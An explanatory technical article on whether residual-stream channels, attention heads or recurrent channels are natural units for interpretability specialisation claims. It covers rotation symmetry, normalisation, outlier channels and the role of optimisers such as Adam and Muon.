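# Privileged bases and whether single channels or attention heads are the right unit for specialisation claims

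## Channels, directions, heads and what a specialisation claim asserts

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Interpretability researchers try to find out which internal parts of a model do which job. They often state their findings as specialisation claims, which are claims that a named component handles one kind of information more than other components do. For example, *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the channels of the language model Mamba into local ones, which respond only to nearby text, and global ones, whose reach is about as long as the texts used to train the model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists comparable claims that some attention heads specialise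 in syntax, some in which expressions refer to the same thing, and some in links across long stretches of text.

Claims like these depend on the channel or head being a natural unit. It might instead be an arbitrary one, capturing only part of the information carried by a combination of many channels or heads. Whether it is a natural unit varies from one part of a model to another, for geometric reasons.

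### Vectors, channels and directions

At every token position, each layer of the model produces an activation vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A list of *d* numbers fixes a point in a space with *d* axes, just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper. The set of axes is a basis, and the numbers are the point's coordinates in that basis. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. A channel is one coordinate in the basis that these weights use.

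A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the same space. How far a vector extends along a direction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Channel 1 is the direction (1, 0), so its reading is the first number, 3. Channels are therefore a tiny fraction of all directions. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, two directions at an angle to each other span a plane.

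A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this word is plural". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. They acknowledge that this is a substantive claim about networks and consider three definitions of "feature" without committing to one.

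Suppose a tiny model has two channels. It represents "the word needed here stands far back in the text" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "the word needed here stands close by" along (0.8, −0.6). At strength 10, the distant feature produces the activation (6, 8) and the recent one produces (8, −6). A researcher who inspects one channel at a time will find that channel 2 responds somewhat more strongly to distant text and channel 1 to recent text, and may well report two mildly specialised channels. If the researcher measures along the two feature directions instead, each responds to only one feature. Both sets of measurements are correct. If nothing in the model treats the channel axes differently from other axes, one can rewrite the weights so that the feature directions become the channels, without changing any output.

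### How information moves in a transformer and in a recurrent model

Most language models are transformers. The usual vocabulary for their parts comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations in a common notation. In this picture every token position has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as a learned list of numbers for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from a feed-forward block:

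new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices of its own, here simply Q, K, V and O. A matrix turns one vector into another, each of whose entries is a weighted sum of the old ones. At position *i*, a head works as follows:

1. It multiplies the residual vector at *i* by Q to get a query, and the residual vector at every position *j* up to and including *i* by K to get a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, of *m* numbers each.
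2. It scores each position *j* by multiplying query and key entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by √*m*.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
4. It multiplies each residual vector by V to get a value, adds the values together in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by O, and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*.

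In this basic form, Q and K matter only through their product, and so do V and O. The first product, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there.

Since everything enters the residual stream by addition, the stream's state at any layer is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of every head and feed-forward block so far. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that if someone adds an extra vector at one layer, the later layers do not simply pass it along. Each of them rescales its input and applies nonlinear functions to it, so its own contribution also changes, in ways that the added vector alone does not predict. Researchers can therefore read off what a head added, but they need experiments to find out how much the addition mattered.

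A recurrent model such as Mamba works differently. It carries a state, a memory of fixed size, and updates it at every token. For a single memory cell the rule is:

new memory = decay factor × old memory + input weight × current input

The decay factor lies between 0 and 1. A constant factor of 0.5 leaves an eighth of a token's contribution after three more tokens, and a factor of 0.99 leaves 97% of it. Mamba computes its decay factors from each token and gives every channel several cells. In this update, each cell draws on its own previous value and no other cell's, whereas the matrices that read from a residual stream mix all of the stream's channels.

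### Three senses of "privileged"

The term "privileged basis" is meant to capture that contrast. It refers to a set of axes that are treated differently from all other axes, but researchers use "privileged" for at least three kinds of special status.

In one sense, a basis is privileged because of the model's architecture. Elhage and colleagues use the term when a layer's design, typically an activation function, makes the axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. Their standard example is the inside of the feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function acts separately on each number, or neuron. The residual stream has no elementwise step like this, so they class it as non-privileged. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) makes a comparison with computer memory. Processors have operations that act on whole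 bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte instead of scattering it randomly across memory.

Training can also favour particular axes when the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a transformer with 1,280 residual channels. A typical layer had 20 to 60 channels with extreme values, whereas large features should spread over many channels if the basis were arbitrary. The experiments suggested that the training process was the cause.

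The remaining sense is that the axes are meaningful to an interpreter because they match properties a person can name. Neither the architecture nor training has to produce this match. Olah gives the example of a space of word vectors with directions for singular–plural, male–female and large–small. A researcher could rotate the space until those directions became its axes, which would then be meaningful only because the researcher had chosen that rotation.

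A basis can therefore be privileged in one sense and not in another. An outlier channel stands out because of training, but it may not correspond to any recognisable concept. The architecture privileges the neuron basis, yet individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, randomly rotated a layer of a trained image classifier, froze it, and retrained the layers after it. Retraining could not repair the damage, so the axes mattered. But networks that started from different random weights did not converge on the same axes.

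*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for language models. The researchers test separately whether axes recur across independently trained models and whether they match nameable features. Both tests compare a model's own residual axes with random rotations of the same space. To test recurrence, they matched each channel of one model to its best counterpart in another and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher on the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. The models' own axes also matched grammatical and word-meaning properties better, on average, than randomly rotated axes did, but much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find.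 A residual channel is therefore a slightly better candidate for the unit of specialisation than a random direction, and a much worse one than a well-chosen direction. De Varda and colleagues stress that a privileged axis may still respond to many things, so its advantage over a random direction does not show that a channel has a single function.

### Taking the claim apart

Consider the sentence "channel 17 specialises in distant information". It makes four assertions:

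1. Channel 17 is a unit, and not an arbitrary slice through something larger.
2. It carries more information about distant text than about recent text.
3. The model uses that information.
4. Other units do not do the same job.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Units carry information that the model doesn't use often enough that Mueller and colleagues treat confusing the two as a persistent source of false positives. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) includes an example in its review of work on units that seem specific to one human language. Tang and colleagues picked out such units by their activity, switched them off, and saw the model get worse in that language. Le and Li later intervened directly on units chosen by the same method, and these units scored near zero on a measure of language-specific function.

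To test whether a model uses a unit, researchers ablate it (remove or overwrite its activity) and measure how performance changes. They need to compare this change with the effect of ablating random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon cut performance by 7.61% on average across models. Ablating a random 1% cut it by 1.68%, so a fair part of the drop would occur whichever units were removed.

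A small effect is harder to interpret because other units may carry the same feature, so it doesn't prove that the ablated unit is idle. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of prediction error), but removing the feature's whole direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction of the same size. Many units carried the feature, and no single one was necessary. Heads raise a similar problem. Mueller and colleagues note that other heads sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

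The Mamba claim looks unevenly supported across the listed assertions. Ye and colleagues call a channel global if the product of its decay factors over the training length stays above a threshold. This measures how long the channel can retain information, which bears on the second assertion. They then changed only the global channels, keeping unimportant tokens out of their memory. In Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer, average accuracy on a set of long-text tasks rose from 2.72% to 13.83% at 32,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses those channels. It doesn't show whether local channels serve some of the same function, because the paper's two ablation studies vary the threshold and the calibration text and do not silence one group of channels to compare it with the other. Ye and colleagues also assume that channels are the right units.

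This last assumption, the first on the list, comes before the rest. In the two-channel model above, channel 2 does carry more about distant text, and ablating it would do harm if later layers read the distant feature. A researcher could report all of that correctly and still be describing the way the weights happen to be written down, because an equivalent copy of the model could put the whole feature in channel 1. Whether this can happen depends on the kind of component:

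- **Residual channels:** one coordinate of the residual stream handles a certain kind of information.
- **Attention heads:** one head handles a relation or a range of distances, as in claims about "retrieval heads", which copy a needed token from far back.
- **Coordinates inside heads:** particular entries of a head's queries and keys serve short or long distances.
- **Recurrent channels:** a channel with slow decay keeps old text, and one with fast decay keeps recent text.

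## Why residual-stream channels have no built-in meaning

The design of a standard transformer favours no axes in the residual stream, because you can rotate the whole stream of a trained model and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. After the rotation, the channels correspond to different directions in the original stream.

### Rotating the stream

A rotation is multiplication by a matrix R that preserves all lengths and all angles. (Mirror images also qualify. The general name for such a matrix is orthogonal.) Its transpose, written Rᵀ, undoes it, so RᵀRx = x for every vector x. Now change a transformer's weights as follows:

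1. Replace the starting vector e of every token by Re.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ. These are the Q, K and V of each head, the input matrices of each feed-forward block, and the final matrix that turns the stream into next-token scores.
3. Replace every matrix O that writes to the stream by RO. These are the output matrices of the heads and of the feed-forward blocks.

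When the first layer reads the rotated stream Rx, it computes WRᵀRx = Wx. Its queries, keys, values and neurons are therefore exactly what they were, and so is its internal result z. It then writes ROz where it used to write Oz, and the stream becomes

Rx + ROz = R(x + Oz)

The resulting residual stream is a rotated version of the old one. Each later layer also receives a rotated stream, and the final matrix undoes the rotation. This changes the residual channels but not the heads or neurons. Heads have internal symmetries of their own, which need separate treatment.

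The same rotation R must apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream. If the stream and the new output were rotated differently, their sum would not be a rotated copy of the original sum. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses a separate rotation for each block, and therefore has to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past the block. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) reports a test on a small, randomly initialised transformer, in which one shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, while an independent rotation for each matrix clearly shifted them. Channel 17 is therefore the same axis at layer 3 and layer 20, and the arbitrary choice of axes is made once for the whole model.

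Even the number of channels is not fixed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that R can be a tall rectangular matrix, which gives an equivalent model with a wider stream.

### A two-channel example

Take a two-channel stream again, this time with a recent-text feature of strength r along (1, 1)/√2 and a distant-text feature of strength d along (1, −1)/√2. The channels then hold

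channel 1 = (r + d)/√2

channel 2 = (r − d)/√2

With r = 3 and d = 1, the channel values are 2.83 and 1.41. If a researcher ablates channel 1 by setting it to zero, r and d, measured along the feature directions, both drop by 2, to 1 and −1. If later layers use either feature, the model will probably get worse, and the researcher will conclude that channel 1 matters for both recent and distant text. That conclusion is correct, but it explains little about how the model distinguishes the two.

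Correlations can mislead more badly. If r and d vary independently and by equal amounts, each channel has a squared correlation of 0.5 with each feature, so the channels look like generalists. Now give r nine times the variance of d. Channel 1 then has variance (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and its correlation with r is

(9/√2) / (√5 × 3) ≈ 0.95

The same goes for channel 2. The stream still carries d perfectly, since subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 and dividing by √2 gives d. But both channels now look like recent-text specialists, and the stream doesn't seem to represent distant text, because a feature that varies a lot will dominate every channel it contributes to, whatever else those channels carry.

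Rotating the stream clockwise by 45 degrees turns channel 1 into r and channel 2 into −d, so their values become 3 and −1. A later neuron that picked out the distant feature with weights (0.71, −0.71) now has weights (0, −1) and still receives 1. Each channel is now fully specialised, so zeroing channel 1 removes r and leaves d unchanged. The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every text, so the degree of specialisation depends entirely on which of the two equivalent weight files the researcher uses.

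The rotation doesn't change the angle between two features. It also doesn't change the dot product of a feature's direction with the weights that read it, which measures how strongly a neuron responds to that feature. Claims about these quantities therefore describe the model rather than the choice of basis. One can test any other claim by rotating the model and checking whether the claim still holds.

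### What normalisation permits

If layers read the stream directly, R could be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square value. For a stream of n channels this is

rms(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n)

The sum of squares is the squared length of x. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change the divisor, and normalising the rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalised one. Stretching one channel changes the divisor by a different factor for different inputs, and no fixed correction to the weights can make up for that. For example, doubling channel 1 turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (6, 4), which has length 7.2, but leaves (0, 5) unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling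 Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also allow a single scale factor common to all channels, since the division removes it.

RMSNorm usually has a second step that multiplies each channel by its own learned gain. Unless all the gains are equal, this step blocks the rotation, but folding the gains into the next matrix allows any rotation. For example, if the gains on two channels are 2 and 0.5 and a neuron's weights on them are 3 and 4, then weights of 6 and 2 with no gains give the same result.

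Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which rotations are permitted when the gains are left in place. If every two channels have different gains in at least one layer, as they did in five public models Sweeney checked, the only permitted rotations are those that reorder the channels and flip their signs. The gains therefore give channels a special status in the stored file, but the folded version computes the same function without them. (The gains may still matter during training, when each channel's gain is a separate number to adjust.) Even in the stored file, a channel's number and sign have no meaning. Sweeney notes that channel 17 in one file can be minus channel 203 in an equivalent one.

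Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the average of all channels from each channel. This removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). That direction is therefore special, but it involves every channel equally. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rotation commutes with the subtraction only if it maps this direction to itself or to its opposite. The restriction disappears if the average is subtracted earlier, from everything about to enter the stream, because LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm.

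Without that conversion, LayerNorm's basis dependence concerns only one direction among hundreds or thousands, but it is not safe to ignore in a trained model. Sweeney flipped channel signs independently in the trained GPT-2, a change incompatible with LayerNorm's averaging step, and the output scores moved by as much as 105.8. Permitted relabellings moved them by at most 0.00013 across seven models. In the test by Gong and colleagues, switching to LayerNorm disturbed the rotated model's predictions only slightly, but that model was untrained.

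A few designs are real exceptions. Gemma-2 passes the output of each attention and feed-forward module through a further RMSNorm, with gains, before adding it to the stream, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a similar placement for the language model OLMo 2. These gains can't be absorbed into later matrices, because the stream mixes many contributions that each have their own gains, or into the matrix before the norm, because changing that matrix would change the divisor. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that a rotation alters the function of such a model. The architecture therefore distinguishes the model's residual channels to some degree, which depends on how unequal the gains are.

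### Rotating trained models

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round each coordinate separately, so rounding alone could make the stored axes matter. Elhage and colleagues, in the study of extreme channel values discussed earlier, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. They trained it using a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all channels, which performed as well as LayerNorm. Then they drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Rotation tended to raise the model's loss of about 3.02 nats slightly, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random starts. So rounding does not tie a trained model to its axes. The test does not show how the model came to have those axes, since the rotation happened after training.

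Engineers now rely on the symmetry in much larger models. SliceGPT uses it for pruning, which means deleting parts of a model to make it smaller. It rotates the stream so that activations are largest along the first channel, next largest along the second, and so on, then deletes the last channels. To do this, it needs a different rotation for each block. Cutting 25% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for LLAMA-2 70B. More recent pruning work, such as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), builds on the same symmetry.

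Ashkboos and colleagues planned to compare SliceGPT with a simpler method that deletes the stored rows or columns with the smallest norms. They dropped the comparison because perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. Stored channels are evidently poor units to delete. But the collapse would be surprising if the stored axes were no different from random ones, because deleting a few random directions out of thousands should remove only a small part of each feature and do little harm. Some of the deleted columns probably mattered far more than a random direction would, which hints that training had made certain channels unusual.

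*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation to help with quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so one huge entry in a vector forces coarse steps on all the others. A suitable rotation spreads the huge entry out. For example, it can turn (100, 1, 1, 1) into (51.5, 49.5, 49.5, 49.5), and the effect is much stronger with thousands of channels. After the rotation, the activations between blocks have no outliers, and the model's output is the same apart from rounding. With 4-bit weights and activations, the perplexity of LLAMA-2 70B rose from 3.32 to 3.79. The perplexity of the smaller LLAMA-2 7B rose from 5.47 to 6.10 with QuaRot, and to 83.12 with SmoothQuant, an earlier method without rotations. This matters for specialisation claims because a channel can have extreme values in one copy of a model and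 unremarkable ones in an equivalent copy.

### Do separate training runs choose different axes?

The derivation proves that equivalent models with other axes exist, but not whether two training runs will end up with different ones. McCann (2026) examined this in two settings in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The first was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. The second was a set of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with 512 residual channels, each trained from a different random seed.

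McCann trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of feature directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model mostly scored below zero on the activations of another, and as low as −2.11. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that brought the second model's activations closest to the first's. With that rotation applied, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

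According to McCann, these fitted rotations are uniformly random, meaning no orientation of the axes is more likely than any other. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

- **Distance from no rotation.** McCann measures how far each fitted rotation R is from leaving everything in place. The average was 31.99, and the prediction for a random rotation is √(2 × 512) = 32.00. But this distance depends only on the diagonal of R, so it shows only that channel 17 in one model does not generally line up with channel 17 in the other. Shuffling the channels at random would typically give 31.97, and a shuffle keeps every channel intact under a new number.
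- **Turning angles.** The angles through which R turns (from its eigenvalues) match those of random rotations, with a p-value of about 1. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. A random shuffle of 512 channels also has angles spread almost evenly round the circle.
- **Distance from the nearest shuffle.** This was 29.6, and it is the statistic that bears on channels. It works out to an average overlap of 0.14 between a channel and its matched partner, where a pure shuffle would give 1. Most channels in one model must therefore spread over many channels in the other. Because this is an average over 512 channels, a handful that carried over intact would barely change it.

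We would also expect a random-looking R if we fitted a rotation between two models with nothing in common, so the evidence for shared features has to come from how well the models match after the rotation. Those results are mixed. In the bracket model, noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations had reconstruction scores of 0.94 to 0.98, close to the 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence of shared features. A stricter check is whether a given feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is a real gain but leaves a lot unexplained.

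Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, the feature directions the autoencoders learned on different Pythia models already matched closely, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). If a random rotation separated the models, even the best match among thousands of directions should have a cosine below about 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the part of the autoencoder that writes features out matches across models, while the part that detects them does not. Alternatively, the autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models.

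The models are also not exact rotated copies of each other. In the bracket model, the best alignment of the weights that McCann found missed the preset threshold by a factor of more than 260. In the Pythia stack, McCann fitted a new rotation at each of seven positions, whereas the exact symmetry requires one rotation for the whole stream. The evidence suggests that features in separately trained models partly correspond, and that they match as directions rather than as individual channels.

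*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reaches a related result with a stronger control. Oskin trained 12-layer models of GPT-2's size and compared two that differed only in their random seed. Oskin first aligned their read-outs, the directions from which the final matrix reads off the next token, and these matched fairly well. The directions in which the two models held concepts at intermediate layers were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 for a random orientation and about 20 for repeat measurements within one model. If the models had been exact rotated copies, aligning the read-outs would have aligned the concepts too. Training therefore seems to leave more freedom than the exact symmetry does. Oskin also drew a basis at random and added a term to the training objective that rewarded the earlier layers for using it. The trained models used it, and perplexity rose only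 from 19.1 to 19.5.

### What the symmetry leaves open

Residual channels need not mean anything, but they still can. The derivation shows that many different weight files give identical outputs, and training produces one of them. It could produce the one in which each channel is a pure specialist, as in the rotated two-channel stream. If some part of the training process makes such files more likely, channels will carry meaning even though the architecture doesn't require it.

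The extreme channels and the slight recurrence of axes across models described earlier are signs of a mild preference. Sweeney tried to match individual channels between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and found stable counterparts for only 0.5% to 3.1% of them. A claim that a residual channel specialises therefore needs evidence about that channel in that trained model, because the architecture provides none.

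Replication can be misleading when the models share a base. Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of channels kept their positions among models fine-tuned from the same base, so a finding about channel 17 could hold in a dozen such models simply because they all inherited the same axes.

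## Why some residual channels stand out after training

The architecture gives no residual channel special status, but some stand out after training. Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's finding that certain residual channels in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. Researchers had already found such outlier channels in BERT, an older transformer, and mostly attributed them to LayerNorm's learned parameters, according to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Capping the outliers in a trained model severely damages it.

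The residual channels that stand out after training look like a counterexample to the view that channels have no built-in meaning. How much they support claims about single channels depends on what singles out the channel axes and whether the effect extends to the thousands of ordinary channels.

### Measuring how much the axes stand out

Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no cut-off for what counts as an outlier. They chose kurtosis, which they computed over the channels of one token's activation vector and then averaged over many tokens. For channel values x with mean μ,

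kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight. If half of 1,000 channels have the value 1 and the other half have the value −1, the kurtosis is 1. Changing a single channel to 20 raises it to about 82.

An arbitrary basis should give a kurtosis of 3. In such a basis, each feature lies along a random direction, which is equivalent to drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. The feature's contributions to the channels therefore look like normal draws. Sums of normal draws are also normal, so adding several features still gives a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is 0 for an arbitrary basis.

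A kurtosis well above 3 therefore shows that the axes are special, but they can also be special when the kurtosis is 3. If each channel carried exactly one feature and the strengths of the features followed a bell curve, every channel would be a perfect specialist and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, since they expect most features to be absent from most tokens. A high kurtosis is also weak evidence about ordinary channels. In the example above, the kurtosis went from 1 to 82 while 999 of the 1,000 channels stayed the same.

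### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the kurtosis of the residual stream activations was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested possible causes of the high kurtosis one at a time.

The first possible cause was LayerNorm. A model trained with single-gain RMSNorm instead had equally or slightly more extreme outliers. LayerNorm is therefore not necessary for outliers, although it might still contribute.

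Rounding was harder to exclude because the rotation test covered only the finished model, and rounding might still have affected the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

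The activations looked different when rotated into the coordinates in which the layers store their weights. There, the model with one shared rotation had outliers as extreme as the original model's, while the model with independent rotations had only slight ones, mainly in early layers. So the outliers follow the coordinates of the weights rather than those in which the stream sums its contributions, which is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as their cause. They also depend on many layers using the same axes.

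That left the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues considered the Adam optimiser the most likely cause, but only by elimination, and they allowed that the cause might be a mechanism nobody had identified yet.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

At each training step, the computer works out a gradient, which is a list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight by the same multiple of its slope. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the slope and one of its square, and uses

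step = learning rate × average slope / √(average squared slope)

On the first step this ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight, however steep its slope. If two weights have slopes (5, 1) and the learning rate is 1, Adam moves them by (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign that points the step downhill. If the same weights are stored in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the slopes become (2.83, 4.24) and Adam again moves by (1, 1), but this step is (1.41, 0) in the old coordinates. Adam has moved in a different direction even though the model and the data are the same. SGD would have moved along (5, 1) in the old coordinates both times.

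Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to Adam's squaring of gradient entries, which doesn't commute with rotation. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Reordering the coordinates only reorders the squares, and flipping a sign leaves them unchanged. Adam therefore makes the set of channel axes special, but the channels' numbering and signs are arbitrary.

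Muon, a newer optimiser, works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 and Σ lists how strongly the gradient acts along each pair of them. Muon replaces all the non-zero strengths with 1 and steps along UVᵀ. Rotating the coordinates by a matrix Q changes the gradient to GQ = UΣ(VᵀQ) and the step to UVᵀQ, which is the old step rotated by Q. In practice Muon does this to a running average of gradients, which rotates in the same way. Singh proves a general version for rules that use only the current gradient: the step rotates with the gradient exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix computed from GGᵀ. Rotating G leaves GGᵀ unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity, so H stays the same and only the final G rotates.

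Singh then tested how much this matters in training, using transformers with two layers and four heads that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed exactly the same function at the start, but Singh had rotated the queries and keys of every head in one of them. Singh then trained both on the same data in the same order. To measure the effect of rounding alone, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷ in their weights.

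Under Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed after a single step, by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the difference between the rotated models' query-key matrix products was 56% of the size of the product itself. The initial rotation cancels out of this product, so the two models had learned different rules for where to attend, not the same rule in different coordinates. With SGD, and with a version of Adam that shares one scale among all weights, the rotated pairs stayed as close as rounding allowed. With Muon, the rotated and perturbed pairs both drifted apart late in training, by the same amount.

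Singh's experiment shows that the solution Adam finds depends on the axes. It doesn't show whether this dependence produces outlier channels, because Singh compared attention matrices and not the sizes of residual channels. The models were also tiny, and the rotation was inside the heads, although the algebra is the same for the matrices that read from the residual stream.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, show that Adam also benefits from the axes in which the weights are stored. They rotated the gradients of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting steps back. Rotating across all the network's weights slowed training by 16%. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did not slow it and may have helped slightly. In a matrix that reads from the residual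 stream, each of those weights applies to a different residual channel. So the axes that help Adam need not be the residual channels, at least in the matrices that read from the stream. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that their rotated models trained as well as the original.

### Training without Adam's preference for axes

A direct test is to change the optimiser and measure the outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues did this in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), using 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. They also designed OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Most of the models used a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets a head give little weight to every token instead of having to distribute a total weight of 1.

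| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (squares slopes, like Adam) | one shared | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
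| OrthoAdam | one per channel | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |

SGD without momentum (a running average of past gradients) produced a poor model, so the model's low kurtosis might only mean that it had learned less. But SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam, after eight times as much training, and still produced hardly any outliers. OrthoAdam is stronger evidence because it reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 with the same amount of training and almost the same perplexity. In this setting, computing Adam's averages along the stored axes causes the outliers.

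The last two rows show that this isn't the only cause. With the ordinary softmax, or with separate gains for each channel, OrthoAdam models had more extreme outliers than the Adam model in the first row. Separate gains would matter because they are tied to the axes, but the softmax result is more puzzling. In Kaul and colleagues' longer training runs, part of the problem was in the first token of the text. In GPT-2 with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam made almost no difference without the modified softmax. A large value along an arbitrary direction would leave the kurtosis near 3, so something else must still be singling out the axes in these models, but the comparisons don't show what it is.

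Results for Muon are similar. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam. It ranged from 67 to 1,575 in Muon models that lacked some of the recipe's other changes, so switching the optimiser was not enough to remove the outliers. It was 0.04 with the full recipe, which combined Muon with a single normalisation gain and an additional learned matrix next to the embeddings (the starting vectors of the tokens). They added the matrix because they still trained the embeddings with Adam, which could otherwise have reintroduced outliers. A model trained with the full recipe stayed free of outliers through 1 trillion tokens.

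Muon has since become common in large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used it for pretraining, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, which used a variant. The second paper also notes that developers typically pair Muon with Adam for embeddings and biases. Given Park and colleagues' results, we should measure a model's outlier channels rather than assume it has none just because its developers used Muon.

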